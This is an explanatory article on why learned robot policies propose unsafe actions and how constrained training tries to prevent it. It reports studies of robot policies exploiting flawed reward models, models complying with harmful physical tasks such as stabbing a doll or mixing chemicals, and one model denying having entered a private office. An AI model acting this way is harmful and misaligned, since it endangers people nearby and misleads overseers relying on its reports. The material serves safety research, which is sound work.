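# Why Learned Robot Policies Propose Unsafe Actions, and How Constrained Policy Generation Tries to Prevent It

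## How a learned robot policy produces an action

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In a learned policy, that function is a neural network that takes in camera images, usually with an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs motions. Robots traditionally used separate modules for perception, planning and control. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe single networks that cover all three as the emerging standard for general-purpose robots. Engineers could specify where an arm must not go in a separate motion planner, but a single network has no equally obvious place for such rules. Some of the motions it generates would hurt people, break things or leave the robot unable to finish its task.

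For example, a robot arm in a kitchen might be told to switch off a hot plate and then put a mug on a drying rack that has a wine glass in front of it. Doing this safely involves two separate requirements: the arm must move around the glass, and it must do the steps in the right order.

### From camera image to proposed action

The policy receives an observation, o, several times a second. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) divides o into the current camera images, the instruction, and the robot's sensing of its own body, such as joint angles and how far the gripper is open. The policy, written π, turns o into a probability distribution over actions, π(A | o), where A is usually an action chunk, a short run of successive commands. A distribution is more useful than a single answer because there may be more than one good action, such as moving past a glass on the left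 or on the right. The robot's software draws one chunk from the distribution, and each command in it is an action proposal until the arm carries it out.

Most current research on general-purpose policies concerns vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Researchers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it further on robot data to output actions. The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model. Li and colleagues describe three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of numerical vectors, roughly one per patch of the image. A language backbone, which is a large transformer, combines those vectors with the words of the instruction. An action decoder then converts the result into robot commands. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the backbone's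 grasp of images and language comes from internet-scale training, while the motor output comes from robot demonstrations. So if the backbone has learned that wine glasses are fragile, that knowledge affects the robot's movements only as far as robot training has connected the two.

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA to date. In a rival approach, a general model writes calls to ready-made motions instead of emitting motor values. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows such a model setting a fallen mug upright by calling functions with names like "grasp" and "place".

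### How the policy learns

Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system records the images and the commands, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ until it reproduces the commands from the images. Li and colleagues give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | observations up to t, instruction) ]

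Here aₜ is the action the demonstrator took at step t, the sum runs over one demonstration, and E averages over the whole collection. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the demonstrator's actions, and it falls as that probability rises. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, notes that with this method nobody has to design a reward, and the robot takes fewer of the risks of learning by trial and error. But the method needs a lot of data. The company Physical Intelligence trained π₀, a widely used VLA whose name borrows the symbol for a policy, on about 10,000 hours of robot operation.

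Reinforcement learning puts a score in the demonstrator's place. The robot tries the task, receives a reward rₜ at each step, and training raises the expected total

J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the mug, a designer might pay 1 when it stands on the rack and 0 at every other moment. Kadam and Parsa report that reinforcement learning from a robot's own deployment has recently become practical at scale. One method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. Its developers used it for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. A failure in that count is a task that went wrong, which need not be a dangerous one, so the figure is evidence of competence first and of safety only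 indirectly.

### The moment of commitment

Large VLAs compute at a few hertz, but motors often need commands tens or hundreds of times a second, so the policy generates actions in chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) works through the timing for a controller that runs at 50 hertz, or one command every 20 milliseconds. The robot carries out the first part of each chunk, often about half, and then switches to the next chunk. If it carries out 25 actions from a chunk of 50, the arm moves for half a second based on one observation. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes synchronous execution as the conventional scheme. In this scheme, the robot finishes all 25 actions before the policy receives a new image. If somebody nudges the wine glass during that time, the arm still completes the motion as generated.

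Generating the chunk takes time too. Black and colleagues cite a version of OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, that still needed 321 milliseconds after its developers had tuned it for speed. At 50 hertz, that is sixteen control steps. A synchronous robot stands still during that time. Asynchronous schemes avoid the pause by computing the next chunk while the current one runs. The best-known of them, real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced, explicitly marks the actions that can no longer be changed. In their illustration, a chunk has sixteen actions and the computation takes four steps. The next four actions of the old chunk will run before the new chunk is ready, so the algorithm freezes them. It can revise the following seven, giving the old plan less and less weight, and it generates the last five from scratch. *React When You Need To* (2026) calls the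 frozen part the "committed prefix".

Commitment is the point after which an action will reach the motors unless something outside the policy, such as an emergency stop, intervenes. It can come a fraction of a second before the motion. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, uses this point to sort the literature. Planning-time methods work on the task plan before the robot starts, policy-time methods shape action proposals before commitment, and execution-time methods watch and correct the robot while it moves. Constrained policy generation is a policy-time method. If a safety check has to run before each new chunk is released, its running time adds to the delay. By the arithmetic above, a longer delay means a longer committed prefix of old actions that the check can no longer stop.

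### What makes a proposal unsafe

An action proposal is unsafe if carrying it out would cause harm or damage, break a stated safety rule, or leave the task unrecoverable. This definition covers more than collisions, and Kim and colleagues also define safety broadly.

Physical harm is the plainest case, such as when the proposed path runs through a wine glass or somebody's hand. Li and colleagues stress that such harm may be irreversible, and that a content filter cannot correct it afterwards as it might correct harmful text. Broken task order is harder to spot. If the arm lifts the mug while the hot plate is still on, the lift may be smooth and collide with nothing, and be wrong only because the hot plate should have been turned off first. Kim and colleagues call this procedural safety, which includes meeting preconditions and staying in states from which the robot can still recover.

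A user may also intend harm. If someone tells the arm to stand the wine glass on the hot plate until it shatters, the arm could do so without a collision and in the order requested, and still cause the harm the user intended. Kim and colleagues classify hazardous instructions as a semantic safety problem, along with goals that the system has misunderstood. They leave deliberate attacks on the model, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, to security research.

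A slipping gripper is a different kind of failure. If the policy proposes a good path around the glass but the wet mug slips out of the gripper halfway along, the proposal was sound and the failure happened during execution. A workable test is whether the glass would still have broken if the robot had carried out the proposal exactly, in the scene as it was. If so, the proposal was at fault. The survey accordingly lists drift during execution and contact hazards separately from faults in generating actions. The remedies also differ. A rule that keeps the arm away from the glass doesn't help with a wet handle, which requires force sensing and a way to recover. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Swinging a wet mug quickly is arguably an unsafe proposal if the gripper would have kept hold of the mug at a slower speed.

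### The constrained form and the three sources

Kim and colleagues write policy generation as an optimisation problem with constraints:

π* = arg max J(π) over all π in Π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

Π is the set of policies that the designers' choices of network, input and form of action allow, and π is one policy in that set. J(π), the objective, measures how well π performs; it may be expected reward, as above, or closeness to the demonstrations. Each of the m functions Cᵢ(π) measures one kind of violation, and a value of zero or less is acceptable. "Arg max" selects the policy with the highest J among those that meet every constraint, and π* is that policy. In the kitchen, C₁ could be the expected number of times per run that the arm hits the glass, minus the number its owner will tolerate. C₂ could be the probability that the mug moves while the hot plate is on, minus a tolerated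 level.

Kim and colleagues use this problem as a common frame for comparing methods, but caution that many of the methods do not literally solve it. The frame is still useful for diagnosis. Plain imitation and plain reward training are the case m = 0, where there are no constraints, so any safety the policy has must come from J and Π.

The survey lists "policy generation and objective risk" among its safety concerns and traces unsafe proposals to three sources: misaligned objectives, unconstrained action interfaces and the loss of long-horizon context. These can be treated as one risk because all three cause errors before the robot commits to an action, so even a perfect gripper and perfect motors would carry out the error. However, they affect different parts of the formula, and any one of them can make the mug task go wrong.

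The objective J may omit harm. If the reward is 1 for putting a mug on the rack, it is the same whether or not the robot breaks a glass on the way, and discounting can even favour breaking it. Suppose the straight path through the glass takes 40 steps and still delivers the mug, while the path round it takes 60. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is about 0.67 for the first path and 0.55 for the second. Imitation learning has a similar problem. If the loss measures only distance from the demonstrated motion, it is the same for a two-centimetre error towards the glass as for a two-centimetre error away from it.

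Even if the designers correct J so that breakages count, the class Π may still permit any action. A policy that outputs gripper positions as unrestricted numbers can express a path through the glass as easily as a path around it. Training makes the bad path improbable in scenes like the training scenes, but not impossible. It is doubtful how much this protects the glass in a slightly different kitchen. Kadam and Parsa cite LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test in which the success rates of OpenVLA and π₀ fell from above 90% in the standard scenes to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A failed task may be harmless, but the result gives little reason to rely on training alone when the wine glass is five centimetres from its usual place. If the policy instead selects from a fixed list of tokens or named skills, a program can at least remove options from that list.

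Π also determines what the policy receives as input, which may lack the history the task depends on. Li and colleagues write the policy as a function of all observations so far. Kadam and Parsa find that, in practice, most VLAs use only the current observation, because long histories take more computation and can lead a policy to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. *AR-VLA* (2026) gives a similar account. Suppose the arm has turned towards the mug and the hot plate is out of the camera's view. The observation can be the same whether the arm has switched the plate off or skipped that step, in which case the policy reaches for the mug with the same probability. It may avoid the glass, set the mug on the rack and leave the plate on.

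Adding the constraint C₂ to the training does not supply the missing fact. Without it, the policy can either leave the mug alone in both cases or go back and press the switch in both. If one button turns the plate both on and off, the second press turns the heat back on.

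## What imitation and reward training leave out

Even if the policy's input showed whether the hot plate was on, the policy could still leave it on if training had not scored that choice lower than switching it off. Training a policy to imitate a demonstrator or complete the task does not necessarily score that choice lower.

### Distance from the demonstrator

If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width s around a predicted action μ_θ(o), the imitation loss for a demonstrated action a is

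−log π_θ(a | o) = ‖a − μ_θ(o)‖² / 2s² + constant

Minimising it is therefore the same as minimising squared error. Some VLAs use absolute error instead. For OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, give

ℓ(Â, A) = (1/Hd) Σₖ Σⱼ |Âₖⱼ − Aₖⱼ|

where Â is the predicted chunk, A the demonstrated one, H the number of actions in a chunk and d the number of values in each action.

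Both formulas depend only on the predicted and demonstrated actions, so a two-centimetre error gives the same loss in either direction. The squared error is 4 cm² whether it occurs in the empty air above the sink or beside a glass that the demonstrator cleared by one centimetre. Averaging over the chunk further reduces the weight of a dangerous error. In a chunk of eight actions with seven values each, opening the gripper one step too early makes only one of the 56 terms wrong, whether the mug is over the rack or a tiled floor.

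A policy that also learns the width s does a little better. If every demonstrator kept to the same narrow path beside the glass, s shrinks there and training penalizes errors more heavily. But the penalty increases because the demonstrators were consistent, and they may be just as consistent when folding a towel, where errors do little harm.

Training on collision-free demonstrations doesn't reliably prevent collisions either, as *SafeDojo* (2026) suggests. *SafeDojo* fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on such demonstrations and tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles. With the obstacles close to the target object, the policy completed the task in 52.1% of runs, but in only 39.0% without touching an obstacle. So a quarter of its successes included a collision, and nearly half did in the group of tasks that vary the object. The count treats light and hard contact alike,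 so it gives little indication of how much would have broken. The result confirms the warning by Kim and colleagues that unsafe behaviour can persist even when a policy completes its task.

### What demonstrations lack

People who record demonstrations try to do the task well, and popular collections of robot video mainly show successful actions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Better Reward Models for Robots*. So when the glass appears in the data, the arm usually goes around it without trouble.

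Near-accidents and recoveries are rare in such data, because a competent demonstrator seldom brings the mug within a centimetre of the glass and then pulls away. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, note that offline demonstrations may lack corrective examples in safety-critical states. Small errors tend to compound over a long task, and if they carry the arm to such a state, the policy has to extrapolate from demonstrations in which everything was going well.

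The data also contain few cases where the right action is to stop. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds that demonstrators have different priorities, such as speed or caution, and that the data don't show which priority a given run reflects. For example, a pause in a recording could reflect caution or indecision.

Liu and colleagues measured how policies behave when their training includes no examples of stopping. They prohibited one task in a simulated suite, let the original policy begin it, and then handed control to an edited policy partway through. When the editing consisted only of further training on permitted tasks, the new policy finished the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs in one suite and 100% in another. Policies edited with some methods designed to suppress a task kept a stove off when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but switched it on in every run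 that they took over midway.

The remedy was to create the missing examples by replacing each recorded action in the prohibited demonstrations with a command to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. Training combined these examples with the original demonstrations of permitted tasks. Completion after takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3% on average, with no recorded drops or falls. Success on the permitted tasks stayed above 93% in the two suites used to test each part of the training separately.

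A competing method pushed the policy away from the prohibited demonstrations without giving it an alternative action. It cut completion to 11.7%, but drops and similar incidents rose to 27.5% of runs, from 12.1% with the original policy. Lowering the probability of a bad action doesn't determine which action replaces it. The hold labels specify a replacement, but they work only where holding is safe, and Liu and colleagues selected tasks on which a scripted hold had already worked. Where holding is unsafe, as with a mug over a burning hot plate, the policy would need a different label.

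### Rewards for success

If the only reward is for getting the mug onto the rack, a run that succeeds at step n returns γⁿ whether or not it breaks the glass. Discounting therefore favoured the 40-step path through the glass (0.67) over the 60-step path round it (0.55). The shorter path would still have the higher expected return if it failed outright in up to 18% of runs, since 0.82 × 0.67 is about 0.55. A designer could subtract a penalty for breakage. If the glass breaks at step 20, the penalty has to exceed about 0.15 for the longer path to have the higher return, or about 0.30 if the direct path breaks the glass only half the time. Without a discount or a penalty, both paths have the same return, so the reward still doesn't favour the longer one.

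*SafeDojo* trained the imitation policy described above further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward for the task alone. Success rose by 2.0 points, to 54.1%, but collision-free success rose by only 0.9, to 39.9%. WMPO, a stronger method that trains the policy inside a learned video simulation, raised success by 8.5 points and collision-free success by 5.9. On tasks that vary the goal, WMPO raised success by two points and lowered collision-free success by two, but differences that small may be noise. Over the whole benchmark, both methods widened the gap between success and collision-free success.

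A success reward can discourage some harm. Removing the safety constraint from the *SafeDojo* method also reduced task success, which *SafeDojo* attributes to collisions that can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target out of place. Training would likewise discourage toppling a glass if it rolled in front of the rack and lowered the return, but not if it fell off the counter out of the way. A success reward thus protects the glass only to the extent that breaking it interferes with the mug task. The alternative is to keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately.

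### Reward models that can be wrong

Reward training also needs a way to judge whether the mug is on the rack. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the real world this usually takes laborious human labelling or brittle hand-written rules. Researchers therefore increasingly use a reward model, often a vision-language model that takes the camera images and the instruction and outputs a score. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically train such models to predict progress in expert demonstrations. A model trained this way inherits the gaps in those demonstrations and gives high scores to runs that look like progress.

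Training a policy to maximize a judge's score favors whatever scores well, including behavior the judge scores highly by mistake. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained to assemble a nut using only the verdicts of an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the model's success verdicts came too early and too often to provide a useful training signal.

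Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that can be easy to miss because success rises too. They fine-tuned a simulated arm's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model from Liang and colleagues. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but runs in which the arm opened a different drawer and left the middle one shut also rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. A second reward model, from Lee and colleagues, had the same effect as Robometer.

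The fault also appeared in 120 trials on a real arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained policies and 10.0% for the policies trained on true completion.

The explanation lies in how reward training redistributes behaviour. Developers commonly maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the starting policy π₀. That problem has an exact solution:

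π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ) / β )

Here τ is one complete run and r(τ) is its reward. The formula multiplies each run's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. When optimisation is gentle (β is large), a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average for the runs it is compared with. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs. Most runs failed without making progress, so opening any drawer scored well above average, and training made both outcomes more common.

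An ordinary accuracy test misses this. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure was a wrong-drawer run. Luo and colleagues used the formula to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of a block-stacking task would go wrong. Wrong-block stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they flagged and disappeared in the other two. The evidence covers only two tasks, but successful predictions made in advance are stronger support than an explanation fitted afterwards.

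Opening the wrong drawer is often harmless. The same mechanism would be more harmful if the arm were told to move the mug and picked up the wine glass instead, since a glass moving towards the rack also looks like progress.

Luo and colleagues propose putting every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started after each simulated run, then rendering the images again and scoring those. This removes the credit for opening the wrong drawer, and wrong-drawer failures on the real arm dropped to 10.8%. But an instruction about a mug doesn't name the glass, so if the arm has knocked the glass over, the procedure stands it up again before the reward model receives the image. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

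The score can also depend on the instruction's wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,390 real-robot runs of known progress with 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per run. The paraphrases swap words, change the sentence structure, or turn an action into a goal, such as "put the mug on the rack" becoming "the mug should be on the rack". The reward should stay the same because the robot's behaviour does. Yet the rewards from many vision-language models changed substantially, and in some cases rewording alone changed the judgement from failure to success. The rewards varied more as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced this variation.

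Dedicated reward models, which had learned from actual robot runs, were much more stable in these tests. But a stable score is no use if it stays the same when the instruction's meaning changes. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer, also a dedicated reward model, can miss such a change. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one.

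### Learning from preferences

It may be easier to say which of two runs was better than to put a number on a broken glass. GRAPE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies this idea to VLAs, borrowing a technique that developers use to train language models. Take a preferred run τ⁺ and a rejected run τ⁻ that start from the same state. Training minimises

L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β ( log [π_θ(τ⁺) / π_ref(τ⁺)] − log [π_θ(τ⁻) / π_ref(τ⁻)] ) ) ]

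where π_ref is the policy before this stage of training and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each inner logarithm measures how much more likely a run has become. The loss falls when the preferred run gains on the rejected one.

GRAPE generates preferences automatically instead of paying people to compare videos. The policy attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts and pairs the best with the worst, and the policy trains on those pairs. The cycle then repeats with new attempts. The score adds together task success, a set of costs that a language model writes for the chosen aim, and the probability of the run under the policy itself. The last term rewards actions the policy is already likely to take, even unsafe ones such as clipping the glass. Because the terms are summed, a successful run with a collision can outrank a failed run without one if the weights favour success.

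Zhang and colleagues trained versions of OpenVLA for different aims and tested them on tasks with obstacles:

| Training aim | Collisions, real robot | Collisions, simulation | Steps, real robot | Success, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 66.5% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 46.0% | 146 | 54.3% |
| Speed | 58.5% | 57.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| Completion | 38.6% | 59.5% | 132 | 58.5% |

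The training objective affects how often the robot collides. On the real robot, training for speed shortened runs and slightly raised collisions, as discounting would suggest, but in simulation collisions fell. Training for completion reduced collisions somewhat in both settings, presumably because a more competent arm makes fewer mistakes. However, in one test with an obstacle between the object and its target, the policy trained for completion hit the obstacle while delivering the object, whereas the policy trained for safety went around it. The safety policy still collided in almost a third of real-robot runs.

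More training of the same kind would probably lower that figure, but the loss gives no reason to expect it to reach zero. The loss comes from the same penalised problem as before, whose solution multiplies each run's old probability by exp(r(τ)/β). That factor is never zero for a finite reward, so any run that was possible under π_ref remains possible. Suppose the base policy hits the glass in 20% of runs and the preferences imply a reward 2β lower for a hit. The odds of a hit fall from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 30, a collision rate of 3.3%. Reducing the rate to one in a million would take a reward gap of more than 12β. Training rarely produces a gap that large, because the gradient for each pair of runs contains the factor σ(−m), where m is the margin between the two runs, already multiplied by β. At m = 5 this factor is less than 1% of its maximum, so the pair has little further effect on the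 policy, even if a run like the rejected one could still kill somebody.

The loss also depends only on how likely the two runs are relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided that the rejected run's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to motions that appear in neither run. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, policies trained with a different loss dropped objects, which illustrates what such motions can be.

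Even the gain in competence has proved hard to reproduce. Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, reran GRAPE on four simulated tasks. Starting from OpenVLA, GRAPE succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for imitation alone. Starting from π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, it did worse than imitation alone, at 53.6% compared with 57.1%. These tests did not measure collisions, so they neither contradict nor replicate the safety result of Zhang and colleagues.

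### Learning from takeovers

Learning from preferences between finished runs requires some runs that went badly. On a real robot, it is cheaper to have a person watch and take over just before the robot causes damage. The takeover also marks a state that ordinary demonstrations lack, such as the robot being a few centimetres from a glass and moving towards it.

Cai and colleagues turn each takeover into training data as follows. The policy proposes an action aₙ, and a simple model predicts where the robot would be if it kept applying that action for the next H steps. The person watches the predicted path and intervenes with an action aₕ if it ends badly. The algorithm then records that aₕ is better than aₙ, at the current state and also at the first L predicted states. Training combines ordinary imitation of the person's corrections with a preference loss:

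L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log π_θ(aₕ | s) − β log π_θ(aₙ | s) ) ] − E [ log π_θ(aₕ | s) ]

The first average is over the recorded preferences, and the second is over the person's corrections. The second term matters for safety because it provides an example of what to do instead of the rejected action.

The method's main assumption is that the same correction stays right along the predicted path. Moving the gripper sideways is a good correction when the mug is 10 centimetres short of the glass, but it may sweep the glass off the counter if the mug is touching it. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the trained policy can perform than the person. The bound includes one term for mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the policy visits, and another for wrong labels. A longer L can cover more of the risky states, but it also produces more wrong labels. Because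 the bound concerns overall performance, it doesn't limit the number of broken glasses.

Much of the recent work on takeovers comes from self-driving cars, where test drivers already provide them. *TakeAD* (2025) replaces the human driver with a rule-based program, which takes the wheel for two seconds whenever a trigger fires. This makes takeovers easy to collect, but the data then contain only the dangers that the trigger detects. Timing also matters, according to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), because an early takeover keeps the policy from reaching the critical states and a late one leaves no room for a correction. It therefore takes over only when simulated manoeuvres show that a collision-free way out still exists. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) criticises earlier methods for learning only from the period after the takeover, which yields policies with small safety margins. For the arm, that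 would mean learning to swerve at the last moment when it could have taken a wider path from the start.

RECAP, the method behind the laundry-folding and espresso-making results, uses human corrections more bluntly. It trains a value function, a network that estimates how well a run will end, and labels each action by whether it turned out better than expected. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, explains that human corrections receive a positive label regardless of the value function's estimate. This adds recoveries that the original demonstrations lacked, but it assumes that each correction was sound, so if the operator saved the mug by shoving the glass aside, the shove also gets a positive label.

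The policy then takes the label as an input, so the operator can ask for "good" actions at run time. Exaggerating the difference the label makes can strengthen this request, but *π\*₀.₆* (2025), which introduced RECAP, warns that doing so too strongly drives actions to the extremes of their range and leads to aggressive behaviour.

### Scoring the stages separately

None of these fixes handles the hot plate well. If the robot delivers the mug but leaves the plate on, a single score for the whole run credits every action in it, including those the robot should have delayed. Stage-aware training splits the run at recognisable events and scores each part separately.

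Xu and colleagues divide a pick-and-place task into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing stages. A new stage begins when sensor or simulator data show that the previous one has ended, for instance when the object has risen above a small height. Their preference method compares two runs on a stage only if the previous stage succeeded. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) applies a similar rule to reinforcement learning. It compares runs on a stage only if they completed the prerequisite stage, and it credits only the actions within the stage being compared.

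If "hot plate off" is a stage that comes before "lift the mug", a run that leaves the plate on gets no reward for delivering the mug, even if the delivery is perfect. Rewarding stages in order is the only training signal discussed here that directly represents the order of steps. It works only if someone has listed turning off the plate as a stage, and the stages that Xu and colleagues describe are those required for the task to succeed. A mug can reach the rack with the plate on, so a designer who thinks only about success has no reason to include that stage.

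The glass fares worse, because avoiding it isn't a stage at all. What Xu and colleagues score within the reaching stage is the average distance between gripper and target, and less is better. If the glass stood between the gripper and the mug, the straight line through it would get a better score than a detour. Their reinforcement learning version adds a bonus for progress at each step, γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), where Φ rises as the arm nears its goal. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in sequence and leave

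γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This reward depends only on where the run began, where it ended and how long it took, so the path in between doesn't count, even if the arm knocked something over. The method works very well for learning the task. On four simulated tasks with a different robot, success rose from 70.5% with an earlier reinforcement learning method to 93.4%. On the hardest task, lifting a peg and standing it upright, success rose from 32.0% to 89.7%. Xu and colleagues did not report collisions.

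## Why refusals in text do not carry over to robot actions

In robot experiments published in late 2026, models that refused dangerous requests in text usually attempted them once they controlled an arm. Developers train general-purpose language models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, so a model may well decline a typed request to heat a wine glass until it shatters. A robot policy that starts from such a model might inherit only some of this caution, and robot training that leaves harm out would not supply the rest.

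Refusals in text may fail to carry over to robot actions for four main reasons. Training on actions may never have rewarded refusing. The model may have no way to decline, because its output is a list of motor commands with no equivalent of the word "no". It may misperceive the scene. The hazard may also be in the scene rather than the instruction, as when the robot is told to move a cup and its arm passes over a laptop. More than one of these can apply to the same robot, but each needs a different remedy.

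### RoboHarm

Robocurve, an independent evaluation company, released the RoboHarm benchmark on 18 September 2026. Its researchers gave control of real two-armed robots to two general models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and to MolmoAct2, an open VLA from the research institute Ai2. Each model received each of five hazardous instructions 20 times, for 300 trials in total. One instruction was to stab a baby doll, and the other four combined household items in ways that could cause an explosion, a fire, an electric shock or poisoning. The researchers used plain requests and did not try to trick the models (Leong, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*).

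*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Fable made 20 of them, all on one task, and Astra made the other two.

A robot policy can fail at a harmful task without refusing it. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how often three models attempted and completed harmful tasks. Astra attempted the harmful task in 97% of its trials and succeeded in 62% of those attempts. Fable attempted 80% and completed 34%. MolmoAct2 refused nothing but completed only 6%, so a score based on completed harm alone would rank it the safest of the three. Its completion rate was low because it manipulates objects poorly, and a more skilful version would presumably do more damage.

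In October, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, used the same five tasks to test whether the change from text to action causes the drop in refusals. They kept each of seven general models fixed and varied only how it responded. The robot results here come from simulation:

| Form of the response | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Text, to a user asking for instructions | 73% |
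| Text, as a plan for a robot at the table | 84% |
| A program that calls ready-made robot motions | 25% |
| Gripper positions, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, from images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

Telling a model that it controls a robot made refusals slightly more common, but they became rare when the model had to produce the robot's actions. On the real robot, models that commanded gripper positions refused 18% of 612 trials, close to the rate in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, refused every text request but none of its trials on the real robot.

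Stabbing the doll was an exception to this pattern. Both Claude models complied whenever a user asked about it in text, but models controlling an arm refused it more than any other task. The rates for individual models and tasks are uncertain because each task had only one wording and a language model labelled the simulated transcripts. However, these weaknesses cannot easily explain a fall as large as the one from 73% to about 20%.

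### Misread scenes

The object list in the table tests whether models fail to refuse because they misidentify the objects. Models that received the list refused no more often than models that had only the images. In three of the five tasks, models with the list refused 51, 53 and 68 of 70 requests when they answered in text, but none when they controlled the arm. Failure to identify the objects can't explain that difference.

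Failure to recognise objects explains some of the real-robot trials. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, and its transcripts describe something like a white bag. In other transcripts, the models recognise the objects correctly but do not infer any danger. Fable read the warning labels on two household chemicals in 21 of 22 trials and tried to mix the chemicals in 18 of those 21. In the task with a pressurised can, the models did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 runs in which they complied, although they cite these hazards in text. Sun and colleagues also found three trials in which GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll and stabbed it anyway. They concede that stabbing a doll is not intrinsically violent, but the same model had refused to do so in every text sample.

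Models seldom refused a task once they had started it. On the real robot, only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through, and in 11 of those 12, the object that prompted the refusal was already recognisable in the first image.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, an Anthropic study by Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (December 2026), gives misperception a larger role. The researchers tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. As robot controllers, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the figures do not reflect real-world rates.

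The two studies may be compatible. A list of objects doesn't include where they are or who is nearby, so it would do little to help a robot that has lost track of its surroundings. But misperception doesn't explain all of Anthropic's results either. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

### No step for declining

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) used tasks whose instructions reveal the danger, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. GPT-6 Astra controlled a small robot arm through a program that ran in a loop. At each turn, the model received the camera images and the instruction, then returned one motion, a signal that it had finished, or a signal that it was giving up. The system prompt allowed the model to give up only on goals that the robot could not achieve.

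Astra never refused in 15 trials. It attempted the harmful task every time and completed it in four. In the other 11, it gave up, each time citing trouble with the manipulation, not the danger. Counting those 11 trials as refusals would have produced a refusal rate of 73% instead of zero.

Grover then showed the same model the same starting images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction. It declined all 15 hazardous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge and did not apply it while acting. The model mentioned grasping in 95% of the logs from its 464 turns of robot control, and mentioned the harm in only three. Most of its cautious remarks were about the robot's own movements, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging a blade.

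The obvious remedy is to ask the model that question before the robot first moves. Grover tested this on recorded images, not a running robot, with one model and three tasks, so it is unclear whether it would catch a danger that appears halfway through a task. The question also invites the model to judge safety, so a reminder in the ordinary prompt might have worked just as well.

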